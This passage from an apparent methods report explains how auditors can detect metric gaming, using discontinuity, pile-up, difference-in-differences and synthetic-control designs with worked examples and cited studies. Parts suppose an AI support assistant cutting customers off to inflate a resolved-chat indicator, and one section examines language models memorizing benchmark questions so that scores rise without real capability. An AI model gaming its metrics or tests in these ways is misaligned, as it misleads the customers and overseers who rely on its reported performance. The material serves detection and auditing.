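The estimate applies only to chats that score about 0.80. It does not show whether the assistant does much better on the simple questions that score 0.95 or inflates the resolved share there even more.

Gaming that affects both sides equally does not change the jump. If the company shortened the timeout for every chat, and this raised the resolved share by 8 points on each side of the cutoff, the jump would stay the same. An auditor using only this design would miss the change, although an interrupted time series around the date of the new timeout could detect it. The jump also understates the assistant's benefit if the assistant gives agents more time for the chats below the cutoff.

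The auditor can use the two designs as a rough check on each other. Suppose the assistant handles 60% of all chats. If its 15-point effect at the cutoff applied to each of them, it would raise the overall resolved share by 9 points. The time-series estimate was 12 points. The other 3 points might come from a change that affected every chat, such as the timeout, or from a larger effect on easy chats, so the gap is a reason for the auditor to look at the change log again.

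### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance and school characteristics, to estimate each public middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labels each student low, moderate or high risk. School counselors mainly use the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommends starting with the high-risk group but does not require it.

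Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that the system sorted students accurately, using records for about 215,000 eighth-graders in four year groups. Nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The scores understated students' chances of graduating, but students with higher scores graduated more often.

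The ranking was less fair between groups. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. A school that worked upward from the lowest score would reach these White students before non-White students who needed help equally.

The system labels a student high risk if their estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of error, is below 0.785. The margin is about 0.03 for nearly every student, so in practice the cutoff between high and moderate risk is an estimated chance of about 0.755. To find out whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers used local linear regression to compare students within 0.01 on either side of this cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

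| Change in label | Effect on on-time graduation | 95% interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

The usual checks revealed no problem. Students did not bunch on either side of the cutoff, and those just above and just below it had similar attendance, backgrounds and schools. The estimate for the high-risk label was 5.7 points with half the bandwidth and 2.4 with double the bandwidth, and both intervals included zero. The effect is uncertain at either bandwidth, which supports Perdomo and colleagues' view that their conclusions are largely insensitive to this choice, but the estimate itself more than halves between the narrowest and the widest. Estimates for girls, non-White students and students from poorer families were −0.1, 1.8 and 2.8 points, all with wide intervals.

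These figures measure the effect of a label, not of any tutoring or counseling that followed it. If the label brought extra help to only one in five borderline students, those students would have to gain an average of 24 points to produce an overall average gain of 4.8. A label's average effect could therefore be small even if the help works well, because few students received it.

A correct prediction helps a student only if someone acts on it and the action works, so the system can sort students accurately without helping them. The interval includes zero, so the study does not establish a benefit. It doesn't establish gaming either, because nobody has estimated how many extra graduates a given gain in accuracy used to bring, which leaves no predicted gain to compare with the actual one. The interval also includes large benefits. A gain of 5 points is about the difference between Wisconsin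 schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation.

Accuracy is also a poor indicator here because, as with the sepsis predictions, effective help makes a warning come false.

Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that better predictions about individuals would do much good. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then took the 11% of students whom each model ranked as most at risk. The graduation rate was 61% in the first group and 68% in the second. Help that raised each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in either group. This assumes that the help works equally well in both groups, and the second group leaves out struggling students in good districts.

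### Scores that respond to treatment

Wisconsin's counselors worked mainly from one score per student, but hospitals may recalculate a patient's risk many times during a stay. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients at a hospital where an AI model warned staff about patients who were getting worse. The warnings were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of needing a rapid response team, moving to intensive care or suffering cardiopulmonary arrest. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, reports that the study's running variable was each patient's highest score during the stay. Gallo and colleagues had noted that the warnings could affect later scores. Hait calculates how misleading a highest score can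 be, but does not reassess their result.

The highest score correctly shows whether a patient ever triggered a warning, but it distorts which patients end up next to the cutoff. Suppose a patient's first score just reaches the cutoff. Later scores would have climbed far above it, but the warning leads to treatment that keeps them down. The highest score places this very ill patient just above the cutoff. No such patient can appear just below it, because nobody there had a warning. So the treated patients near the cutoff look sicker, and the warnings look less useful than they are.

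In one of Hait's examples, warnings that truly lower the risk of a bad outcome by 4 points appear to raise it by 1. More data and a narrower bandwidth don't remove this bias, because the comparison is wrong even at the cutoff. If warnings can only lower later scores, or only raise them, any such bias comes with a jump in the density of scores at the cutoff. But treatment may lower some patients' scores while closer monitoring raises others', and these changes can cancel, leaving no jump for the density test to detect.

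The remedy is to use the first score, which no warning has affected. This makes the design fuzzy, because some patients who start below the cutoff cross it later. In 1,000 simulated samples of 20,000 patients, the estimates averaged −3.9 points, and the true effect was −4. The method assumes that early and late warnings have the same effect. If the support assistant recalculates its confidence after every message, the auditor should use its confidence after the first message.

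### When the operator updates the model or the cutoff

Operators also change the model that produces the scores. Wisconsin trains a new one every year on past students whose graduation results it knows. It trained the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, some of whom had received warnings. If a warning helped a student graduate, that result would lead the new model to give similar students a lower risk. Treating one student thus affects who gets treated later. Statisticians call this interference, and ordinary regression discontinuity assumes there is none.

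Updates also change what a score means. A support chat that scored 0.80 in March may differ greatly in difficulty from one that scored 0.80 in June, after an update. Pooling versions mixes unlike cases, but analyzing each version separately leaves few cases near the cutoff.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine data from all the versions. The method calculates each patient's counterfactual risks, the scores the patient would have received under the models and cutoffs that applied to other patients. Suppose two patients have a 12% risk under every version of a model. The first arrives when the cutoff is 10% and is treated, while the second arrives after it has risen to 15% and is not. Because all their scores match, the second patient's outcome can be used to estimate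 what would have happened to the first without treatment.

The method relies on two main assumptions:

- *Continuity*: average outcomes, with and without treatment, change smoothly with the whole set of counterfactual risks, not just with the current score.
- *Computable counterfactual risks*: the records are complete enough to calculate what each patient would have scored at another point in the sequence.

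The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If a patient's data helped train a later model, moving that patient to a different place in the sequence would have produced a slightly different model. In practice, the researchers apply the models that actually existed and assume that one patient makes a negligible difference to them. They also assume that earlier patients affect later ones only through the scores and cutoffs. Support chats may violate this last assumption, because the assistant also shortens the queue for everyone else.

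The estimate takes three steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the counterfactual risks, with separate curves for treated and untreated patients. There may be thousands of scores per patient, but successive versions are usually similar, so a standard technique (principal component analysis) can reduce them to a few numbers.
2. Use the regression to predict every patient's outcome twice, once with treatment and once without.
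3. Average the differences between the two predictions, giving the most weight to patients whose risk under the latest model is close to the latest cutoff.

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested this on simulated patients with characteristics from a US health survey. In the first test, a clinic referred patients at high risk of heart disease to a prevention program that had room for 30% of them. The cutoff started at a 10% risk. After 400 patients, the clinic began to adjust it every 100 patients, and it settled at about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised the probability of attending by 0.240 (95% interval 0.193 to 0.288). The true effect was 0.247.

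The estimates were less accurate when the model itself changed. The true effect on heart attacks and similar events was 0.090 in both tests, but the method estimated 0.132 with regular recalibration and 0.128 after race and gender were removed from the model. Both estimates were more than 40% too large, though their intervals contained the true effect. Over 2,000 repetitions of each test, the method had less bias and smaller errors than four alternatives. None of the four was an ordinary regression discontinuity, so the comparison does not show how much an auditor gains by using the method instead of simply analyzing the model's latest version.

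The researchers warn that frequent updates can make a model fit noise and give individual patients too much influence over it. They advise operators to wait before the first update, make each change gradual and limit the number of updates. An auditor who arrives later cannot change these choices but can check the update history before deciding whether the method is suitable.

To apply it to the support assistant, the auditor would estimate the effect on the resolved share and on the outcome at the same final cutoff, and then calculate the shortfall as before. This requires the following records:

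- the inputs for each chat, exactly as the model received them when it made its decision
- the first confidence score, unrounded, with the time, the model version and the cutoff in force
- who actually handled the chat, which a fuzzy estimate needs
- whether the chat ended as resolved and whether the customer returned within 14 days
- a working copy of every past version of the model, and the rules for updating the model and the cutoff

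*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that even keeping past scores can require additional data collection. Saved scores alone are not enough here, because the auditor also has to run old chats through newer models and new chats through older ones. If the vendor has deleted an early version, the auditor can analyze only the chats that came in after the company stopped using it.

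## Signs of gaming in the indicator alone

The designs described so far need a record of the outcome, but an outside auditor may have only the indicator. A cluster of cases that barely meet a target can still point to gaming, as can a drop in a language model's test score on questions published after its training data ended.

### Estimating a pile-up

Suppose the support company pays its vendor for each chat that ends within 10 minutes. The number of chats should decline gradually with each extra minute. If many more chats end in the tenth minute than in the ninth, and unusually few in the eleventh, the target has probably caused some chats to end earlier.

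To measure the pile-up, the auditor counts the chats in one-minute bins and fits a smooth curve that ignores the bins around the target:

c_j = β₀ + β₁·w_j + … + β_p·w_j^p + Σ γ_k·1[j = k] + u_j

Here c_j is the number of chats in bin j, w_j is their length, p is the degree of the polynomial and u_j is chance error. Each bin k near the target has its own term γ_k, so it has no influence on the curve. The estimate of γ_k is the observed count minus the count the curve predicts. In an invented month with 20,000 chats, the result might look like this:

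| Minutes | Predicted | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 900 | 960 | +60 |
| 9–10 | 850 | 1,390 | +540 |
| 10–11 | 800 | 500 | −300 |
| 11–12 | 750 | 570 | −180 |
| 12–13 | 700 | 610 | −90 |
| 13–14 | 650 | 620 | −30 |

There were 600 more chats than expected that ended before the target and 600 fewer that ended after it. The target therefore raised the share of chats that ended in time by 3 percentage points.

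This estimate assumes that the counts would be smooth without the target and that the target affects only chats in the excluded range. If the vendor rushed every chat, including those that would have lasted half an hour, the whole distribution would shift and the curve would no longer show what the counts would have been without the target.

Moving cases across a cutoff invalidates a regression discontinuity design, but here it is evidence of gaming. The density test checks only whether the number of cases jumps at the cutoff, while the excess mass also shows how many cases moved.

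The method needs a target that applies to individual cases. A goal of resolving 75% of chats per quarter gives the auditor only one figure per quarter, so there is no distribution of cases to check for clustering.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

From 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, a target the government later lowered to 95%. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) analyzed 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found a very large spike in visits ending just before four hours. Data from a major US hospital showed no such spike.

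The researchers grouped waits into 10-minute bins and fitted a tenth-degree polynomial, excluding waits between 180 and 400 minutes. They chose the lower limit by eye and set the upper limit so that the excess of patients before four hours equalled the shortfall after it. Patients in the affected range spent 21 minutes less in the department than they would have without the four-hour mark. Those whose waits moved from above four hours to below it spent 59 minutes less.

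Staff could have produced the spike by writing down false times. In honest records, each last digit of the waiting times should appear about equally often, and fewer than 1% of records looked false by this test. Many hospitals also missed the target narrowly and paid the fines, when they could have avoided them by falsifying a few more records. Neither finding explains the survey mentioned earlier, in which fewer patients reported being seen in time than the official figures showed.

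Gruber and colleagues then linked the visits to death records. The pile-up just before four hours mixes patients who would have left by then anyway with patients who would have stayed longer and may have been sicker, so comparing death rates on either side of four hours would not isolate the target's effect. Instead, they calculated the death rate that this mixture would have had if the target had not changed anyone's care. In an invented example, 80% of the patients who left shortly before four hours would have done so anyway and have a 2% risk of death, while the other 20% would have left later and have a 3% risk. The expected death rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 3% = 2.2%. If 1.9% died, the target cut deaths among these patients by about 14%.

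Gruber and colleagues estimated that deaths within 30 days also fell by 14%. After a year the reduction was 3%. The calculation assumes that staff sped up a representative sample of the patients who would have waited longer. If staff had chosen the healthier ones, the expected death rate would be too high, and the target would seem to save lives when it did not. The researchers tested this assumption with characteristics that no target can change, such as age, and found averages close to what it predicts. Doctors may still have chosen patients based on information that is not in the records.

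The target also led hospitals to admit more patients, which raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. The additional patients received no measurable extra treatment on the wards, which suggests that hospitals admitted them only to end their recorded waits. Hospitals therefore both gamed the target and treated patients faster. The researchers credit the shorter waits for the fall in deaths because the fall varied with the severity of patients' conditions, as the cut in waiting did, but not with crowding on the wards, which mainly affected how many patients hospitals admitted.

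### Inflated scores on New York's Regents exams

Teachers in New York City produced a similar pile-up by changing exam scores. To earn a standard diploma, most pupils had to score at least 65 out of 100 on each of five state Regents exams, which teachers at their own schools graded. According to Andrews (2016), pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Pupils could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders had the chart that converted raw points into final scores.

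*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examines 1.6 million of these exams from 2004 to 2010. Some spikes in the scores were not caused by manipulation. On one science exam, about twice as many pupils scored 77 as 76 or 78, because two raw scores converted to 77 and only one to each of the neighbouring scores. The researchers corrected for such spikes and used only each pupil's first attempt, since pupils who retake an exam until they pass can also create a pile-up of scores.

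They fitted a sixth-degree polynomial and averaged the number of scores missing just below the pass marks of 55 and 65 with the excess number at or just above them. They set the excluded range in advance from the grading rules, which required teachers to regrade math and science exams scored between 60 and 64. Because they did not adjust the range to make the two numbers agree, the close agreement they found supports the method. The hospital study could not use this check because its procedure forces the two numbers to be equal. In the exam study, they estimated that teachers had inflated the scores on about 6% of all exams, and on 44% of those that would have fallen just short of a pass mark.

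Changes in the grading rules confirmed that the graders were responsible. In 2011 the state told schools to stop regrading exams just below the pass marks, and the manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading. A change in the support vendor's contract could provide a similar test. If the company cut its limit from 10 minutes to 8 and the pile-up moved with it, the usual length of chats could not explain the pile-up.

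School ratings and performance pay did not explain the pattern, and Dee and colleagues suspect that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but graduation is a poor outcome measure here because it depended directly on the inflated scores. Inflation lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to pupils moving on without a solid grasp of the basics.

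An auditor could not have told from the counts alone how the two cases differ. A patient who moved across the four-hour mark left the department sooner, but a pupil whose score moved from 62 to 65 knew no more than before.

### Test scores before and after a training cutoff

Companies often choose a language model by its score on a benchmark, a set of test questions. Developers train these models on text from much of the web up to a certain date, the training cutoff. If a question and its answer were online before then, the model may have memorized them, a form of metric gaming that raises its score without making it more capable. The model is much less likely to have seen questions published after the cutoff, so a drop in its score at that date may indicate memorization.

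Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, applied this idea to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021. They used programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and mathematical puzzles from Project Euler, both of which had been adding problems for more than ten years. Neither model solved any of the 70 or so puzzles that Project Euler published after the cutoff.

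Later problems might be harder, so the researchers also counted how often each problem appeared in public code on GitHub. For Codeforces problems of equal difficulty released before the cutoff, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of this count was associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's code passed a test. After the cutoff, the estimate was 0%, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to 1.4%. Greater difficulty alone would lower the scores but would not obviously remove this link. Roberts and colleagues accept that some unmeasured factor may have affected both a problem's online presence and the models' success.

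*LiveCodeBench* (2024), a benchmark of dated programming problems, lets researchers repeat the comparison as new models appear. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems dated after its cutoff, and a DeepSeek model's scores fell on problems dated from around its release. Other models showed no drastic change.

### Why a drop can mislead

The comparison assumes that only memorization changes at the cutoff, so the questions must not become harder on that date. But a model's legitimate knowledge also goes out of date. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set of cases, and attributed this to both memorized cases and outdated medical knowledge.

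Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that outdated knowledge can easily look like memorization. They gave five leading models forecasting questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. More questions would not separate the two explanations, because the same scores are compatible with either no memorization or a great deal of it.

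The reported training cutoff may be wrong as well. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) notes that effective cutoffs often differ from reported ones. New questions can also have older versions. *MathArena* (2025) found that eight problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, had already appeared online in similar forms.

A steady score can also mislead. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Test of Time* with questions based on dated research papers. When a language model wrote multi-step problems from the papers, eight models scored on average 2.2 percentage points higher on material from after their cutoffs. Fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from abstracts mostly showed the expected drop. Rewriting the problems in LiveCodeBench without changing their solutions also removed the clear drop that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown.

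A steady score does not prove that the training data left out the source material. The score can still accurately reflect the model's ability, because a model that cannot recognize a rewritten problem gains little from having seen the original. For an auditor, how much seeing the original raised the score matters more than whether the model saw it.

### Using a second model as a check

A model with a different training cutoff can show whether the questions became harder. Suppose the support vendor advertises the assistant's score on a public set of dated customer questions. The assistant answers 84% correctly from the six months before its cutoff and 72% from the six months after, a drop of 12 points. A second model, trained on data from a year later, drops only from 85% to 80% on the same questions. It could have seen all of them, so memorization should not cause a break in its score at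 the assistant's cutoff. The auditor attributes its 5-point drop to harder questions and the other 7 points of the assistant's drop to memorization:

J = (target before − target after) − (control before − control after) = 12 − 5 = 7

Zhang and Stadie made this comparison on LiveCodeBench, using models with 2025 cutoffs as controls. They compared problems from the 160 days before and after each cutoff. The table shows the extra drop, in percentage points, at two cutoffs.

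| Model | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) | 9.0 | −5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cutoff April 2024) | 1.7 | 9.5 |

Each model's score fell at its own cutoff but not at the other's. If harder problems had caused the drops, both scores should have fallen on the same dates. The result for GPT-4o held when the researchers accounted for difficulty, but the result for Claude became marginal.

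The comparison assumes that, apart from memorization, a question's age affects both models in the same way. In a test of GPT-5, the extra drop was −11.9 points, because the control models improved more on later problems than GPT-5 did. Zhang and Stadie treat this as a failure of the assumption, not as evidence that GPT-5 hadn't memorized problems. A very weak control can create the opposite error. When they replaced a well-matched control with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo in a forecasting test, the estimate for another model rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure was statistically significant.

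*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) uses another kind of control, comparing the same model across programming languages. On problems released after GPT-4o's training cutoff, its pass rate fell by 19.2 percentage points in Java, to 32.8%, and by 14.2 points in Scala, to 21.6%. It stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data. This fits memorization, although a low score also has less room to fall.

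The evidence for newer models is mixed. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden change by release year for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known, and found a break at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts, measured in squared error, was 0.078 larger before the cutoff than after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). For scale, a forecast of 50% always has a squared error of 0.25. Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff.

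When GPT-5.5 was compared with models from other companies, its estimated break was smaller, at 0.034, and not significant. Those models could have memorized some of the same answers, which would hide part of the effect. The same test found no significant break for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Kimi-K2.6 at their own cutoffs, but it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.08 to 0.11.

Many benchmarks offer no suitable comparison. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks, every model's training cutoff came after the benchmark's release.

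Neither a break in test scores nor a pile-up measures the effect on the outcome, so neither can establish a shortfall. An assistant whose benchmark score includes 7 points from memorization may still solve more customers' problems than the one it replaced. The 600 chats that moved to just before the 10-minute limit may include some in which the assistant solved the problem quickly and others in which it cut the customer off. If the company later shares its records of which customers came back, the auditor should first check whether customers whose chats ended in the tenth minute came back more often than those whose chats ended in the eighth.

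## Synthetic control and difference-in-differences when some places go without

If a company launches an AI system in some places and not in others, an auditor can compare the two groups over the same months instead of assuming that an old trend would have continued. Wilder and Zhou recommend difference-in-differences when there is one comparable place without the system and synthetic control when there are many.

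### Difference-in-differences

Suppose the support company had launched its assistant only in Ireland and kept human agents in Belgium. In Ireland the resolved share rose from 62% in the year before the launch to 77% in the year after. In Belgium it rose from 60% to 63%. The estimate subtracts one change from the other:

τ_M = (77 − 62) − (63 − 60) = 12

The share of customers who did not return rose from 70% to 71.5% in Ireland and from 69% to 70% in Belgium. The effect on the outcome is therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points, and the shortfall is again 6.7.

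*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) names three crucial assumptions: parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillover. Parallel trends means that without the assistant, the average in Ireland would have changed by as much as the average in Belgium. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives a formal definition, which for these two countries amounts to

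E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | Ireland] = E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | Belgium]

Y(0) is the value without the assistant, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. The two countries can start at different levels. The auditor can check whether they moved together in earlier years, but that does not guarantee they would have kept doing so.

If Ireland would have outpaced Belgium anyway, by δ_M on the indicator and δ_Y on the outcome, the shortfall is wrong by b·δ_M − δ_Y. Suppose Irish customers began asking easier questions, which added 2 points to the resolved share and 1.2 to the outcome. Both estimated effects would be too large, but the shortfall would be correct, because 0.6 × 2 − 1.2 = 0. If Irish agents instead began closing chats sooner, which added 2 points to the resolved share alone, the shortfall would be 1.2 points too large.

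No anticipation means nobody reacts before the launch. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that, if trends would have been parallel had nobody planned a launch, the estimate equals the true effect minus the plan's effect on the measurement taken before launch. For example, if Irish customers held back easy questions until the assistant arrived, and this lowered the earlier share by 1 point, a true effect of 12 points would appear as 13.

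No spillover means the launch in Ireland does not affect Belgium. If the company moved experienced Irish agents to Belgian chats and this raised Belgium's resolved share by 2 points, the estimate would fall to 10.

### Staggered launches

Companies often add countries one at a time. The traditional analysis is a regression with a separate level for each country (α_c) and each period (λ_t):

Y_ct = α_c + λ_t + β·D_ct + e_ct

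D_ct is 1 once country c has the assistant and 0 before. The estimate of β combines many simple comparisons, and in some of them the controls are countries that already have the assistant. If the effect in those countries is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from the estimate. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) discusses these "forbidden comparisons" and gives an example in which every effect is positive but the estimate is negative.

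The same thing could happen to the support company. Suppose Ireland gets the assistant in year 2 and Belgium in year 3. The assistant raises the resolved share by 12 points immediately, but its effect on the outcome grows as the vendor improves the answers.

| True effect | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved share, Ireland | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Resolved share, Belgium | 0 | 0 | 12 |
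| Share not returning, Ireland | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Share not returning, Belgium | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With two countries and three periods, β is the average of two comparisons. The first compares Ireland's change from year 1 to year 2 with Belgium's, and the second compares Belgium's change from year 2 to year 3 with Ireland's. For the resolved share, both give 12. For the outcome, they give 1 and 1 − (7 − 1) = −5, so the estimate is −2, although the true effects average 3. The estimated shortfall is therefore 9.2 points instead of 4.2.

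This bias works against the company because closing chats sooner raises an indicator at once, while real improvements may take months to build up. The regression can therefore exaggerate a shortfall or show one that doesn't exist. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that negative weights are most likely for early adopters and late periods. Here, Ireland's effect in year 3 has a weight of −½. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), which uses overdose deaths as its example, notes that the regression can even give a positive estimate when every true effect is negative.

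Newer methods, including two in the study of doubled pull requests, use as controls only places that do not yet have the system. In the example, they would keep only the first comparison and correctly report an effect of 1 point in year 2. They could not estimate the effect in year 3, because by then every country had the assistant. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) objects to the word "forbidden" and argues that negative weights do not necessarily disqualify an estimate, since parallel trends is often only an approximation too. An auditor can report both kinds of estimate, but should not base an accusation on the older kind alone.

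### Building a synthetic control

If Belgium is a poor match for Ireland, a synthetic control can replace it with a weighted average of several countries that followed Ireland closely before the launch. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) explains the method, which economists developed for events that affect a single region or country.

The auditor first chooses the donor pool, the countries that could contribute to the average. Abadie advises leaving out countries that adopted something similar, suffered a large shock of their own or differ greatly from the treated country. The auditor then finds the weights w_j that minimize the squared gap between Ireland and the average over the months before the launch:

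Σ_t (Y_Ireland,t − Σ_j w_j·Y_jt)²

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. The full method can also match other predictors of the measure, such as chat topics. The estimated effect in each month after the launch is Ireland's value minus the weighted average. The table shows invented yearly averages, in percent.

| Country | Weight | Resolved, before | Resolved, after | Not returning, before | Not returning, after |
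|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.5 | 60 | 63 | 69 | 70 |
| Denmark | 0.3 | 68 | 70 | 74 | 76 |
| Portugal | 0.2 | 58 | 62.5 | 66.5 | 66 |
| Synthetic Ireland | | 62 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Ireland | | 62 | 77 | 70 | 71.5 |

The gaps after the launch are 12 points and 0.5 points. A real analysis would match the monthly figures, because many sets of weights could reproduce a single yearly average.

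The limits on the weights keep synthetic Ireland within the range of its donors. If Ireland had resolved more chats than any of them, no weights would fit and the auditor would see the gap. An ordinary regression can hide this problem by giving some countries negative weights. Abadie illustrates the difference with the effect of German reunification in 1990 on West German incomes. Synthetic West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. Its average income per person in the 1980s was $15,802, compared with $15,809 for the real West Germany and $13,669 for a simple average of the 16 donors. A regression, by contrast, gave Greece a weight of −9%. Because synthetic West Germany is a mixture of five countries, people who know those countries can point out likely biases. For instance, reunification may have diverted trade from Austria and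 slowed its growth too. The estimate would then understate the damage to West Germany.

Difference-in-differences assumes that a shared event would affect every place equally, while synthetic control can allow for different reactions. For example, the Christmas rush may bring more easy questions in countries where people buy more gifts online, but a weighted mixture of other countries that has tracked Ireland through several Christmases will probably react as Ireland does. This requires a long record, because with few months and many donor countries, the weights may fit chance fluctuations. The mixture will then stop matching Ireland after the launch even if the assistant has no effect.

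To check for this, the auditor can recalculate the weights for a placebo date six months before the launch. The gap should stay near zero until the real launch. Abadie also recommends moving the date back to deal with anticipation. This does not in itself bias the estimate, because the method lets the effect differ from month to month. Spillover is harder to avoid, because the countries most like Ireland may also share its agents and customers, and removing them can worsen the fit.

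The weights depend only on data from before the launch, so the auditor can preregister them.

### The permutation test

To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the auditor repeats the analysis for every donor, as if that country had launched the assistant. This gives a ratio for each country:

r_j = (typical gap after the launch) / (typical gap before the launch)

The typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap. Dividing by the earlier gap prevents a country with a poor fit from appearing to have a large effect. The p-value is the proportion of countries, including Ireland, whose ratio is at least as large as Ireland's.

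The count of places with a result at least as extreme as Ireland's always includes Ireland, so with J donors the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J + 1). With three donors it is 0.25, however large the effect. The auditor needs at least 19 donors to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, show how coarse the test is even with a large pool. A well-known study of California's 1988 tobacco law had 38 donor states, and California's ratio was the largest, which gives p = 1/39, or 0.026. If one other state's ratio had been larger, the p-value would have been 0.051. Lei and Sudijono propose a test that leaves out two places at a time, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of places. It gives 0.024 for California. It is little help for a study of four countries, because at the 5% level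 it would guarantee only that the false alarm rate is at most one in four. In simulations with 30 states, though, false alarms were much rarer than the guarantee implies.

The permutation test also assumes that every country was equally likely to receive the system, but a company might choose Ireland because its support team there was already improving. For California, Lei and Sudijono found that the p-value stayed below 0.05 until the states' chances of being first differed from equal chances by a factor of about 1.4.

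In a gaming audit, a high p-value for the outcome can be misleading, because a test with three donors would produce a high p-value even if the assistant had greatly helped customers. The auditor can instead calculate the shortfall, (b × indicator) − outcome, for every country and apply the permutation test to the gaps in this score. Only a positive shortfall supports a claim of gaming, so the test can ignore negative gaps. Abadie notes that ignoring them can make the test considerably more sensitive.

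### One set of weights for both measures

If the auditor fits the two measures separately, synthetic Ireland may consist mostly of Belgium for the resolved share and mostly of Denmark for the outcome. A product recall in Denmark would then distort the estimated effect on the outcome but barely change the estimated effect on the resolved share, and the shortfall would be wrong. If the auditor uses one set of weights for both measures, both estimates come from the same mix of countries. If the recall then lowers Denmark's resolved share by 5 points and its outcome by 3, in line with the slope of 0.6, the two errors cancel in the shortfall.

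Sun, Ben-Michael and Feller (2023), in *Using Multiple Outcomes to Improve the Synthetic Control Method*, compare two ways to find common weights. One matches all the measures at once, month by month, and the other matches their average. They advise dividing each measure by its pre-launch standard deviation so the more variable one does not dominate. With K measures, both methods reduce the upper limit on the bias from fitting noise by a factor of √K, and averaging similarly reduces the limit on the bias from an imperfect fit. For two measures, each limit falls by about 30%. Tian, Lee and Panchenko (2023), in *Synthetic Controls with Multiple Outcomes*, find that matching several measures is particularly useful when there are few periods before the launch.

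A gaming audit may gain less than this. The calculation assumes that chance errors in the measures are independent, but the resolved share and the outcome come from the same chats. The measures must also respond to the same underlying causes. If they used to move in opposite directions, averaging them would cancel the changes that the weights need to match. Sun and colleagues suggest leaving out one measure when finding the weights, then checking how well the weights fit that measure.

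Sun and colleagues applied this to Flint, Michigan, which exposed residents to lead when it changed its water supply in 2014. The data covered four results for pupils in Flint and 54 possible comparison districts. With separate weights, one district made up more than 30% of the synthetic Flint for mathematics but had little or no weight for the other three results. The separate versions matched the years before 2014 almost perfectly, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of fitting noise. Common weights fitted less closely, and they showed lower mathematics scores and more pupils with special needs, but little change in reading or attendance. When the researchers left attendance out of the matching, the weights fitted it poorly. An auditor who found the same poor fit for the outcome measure would have to doubt whether one synthetic country could be used to estimate both effects.

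### Donors that adopt a similar tool

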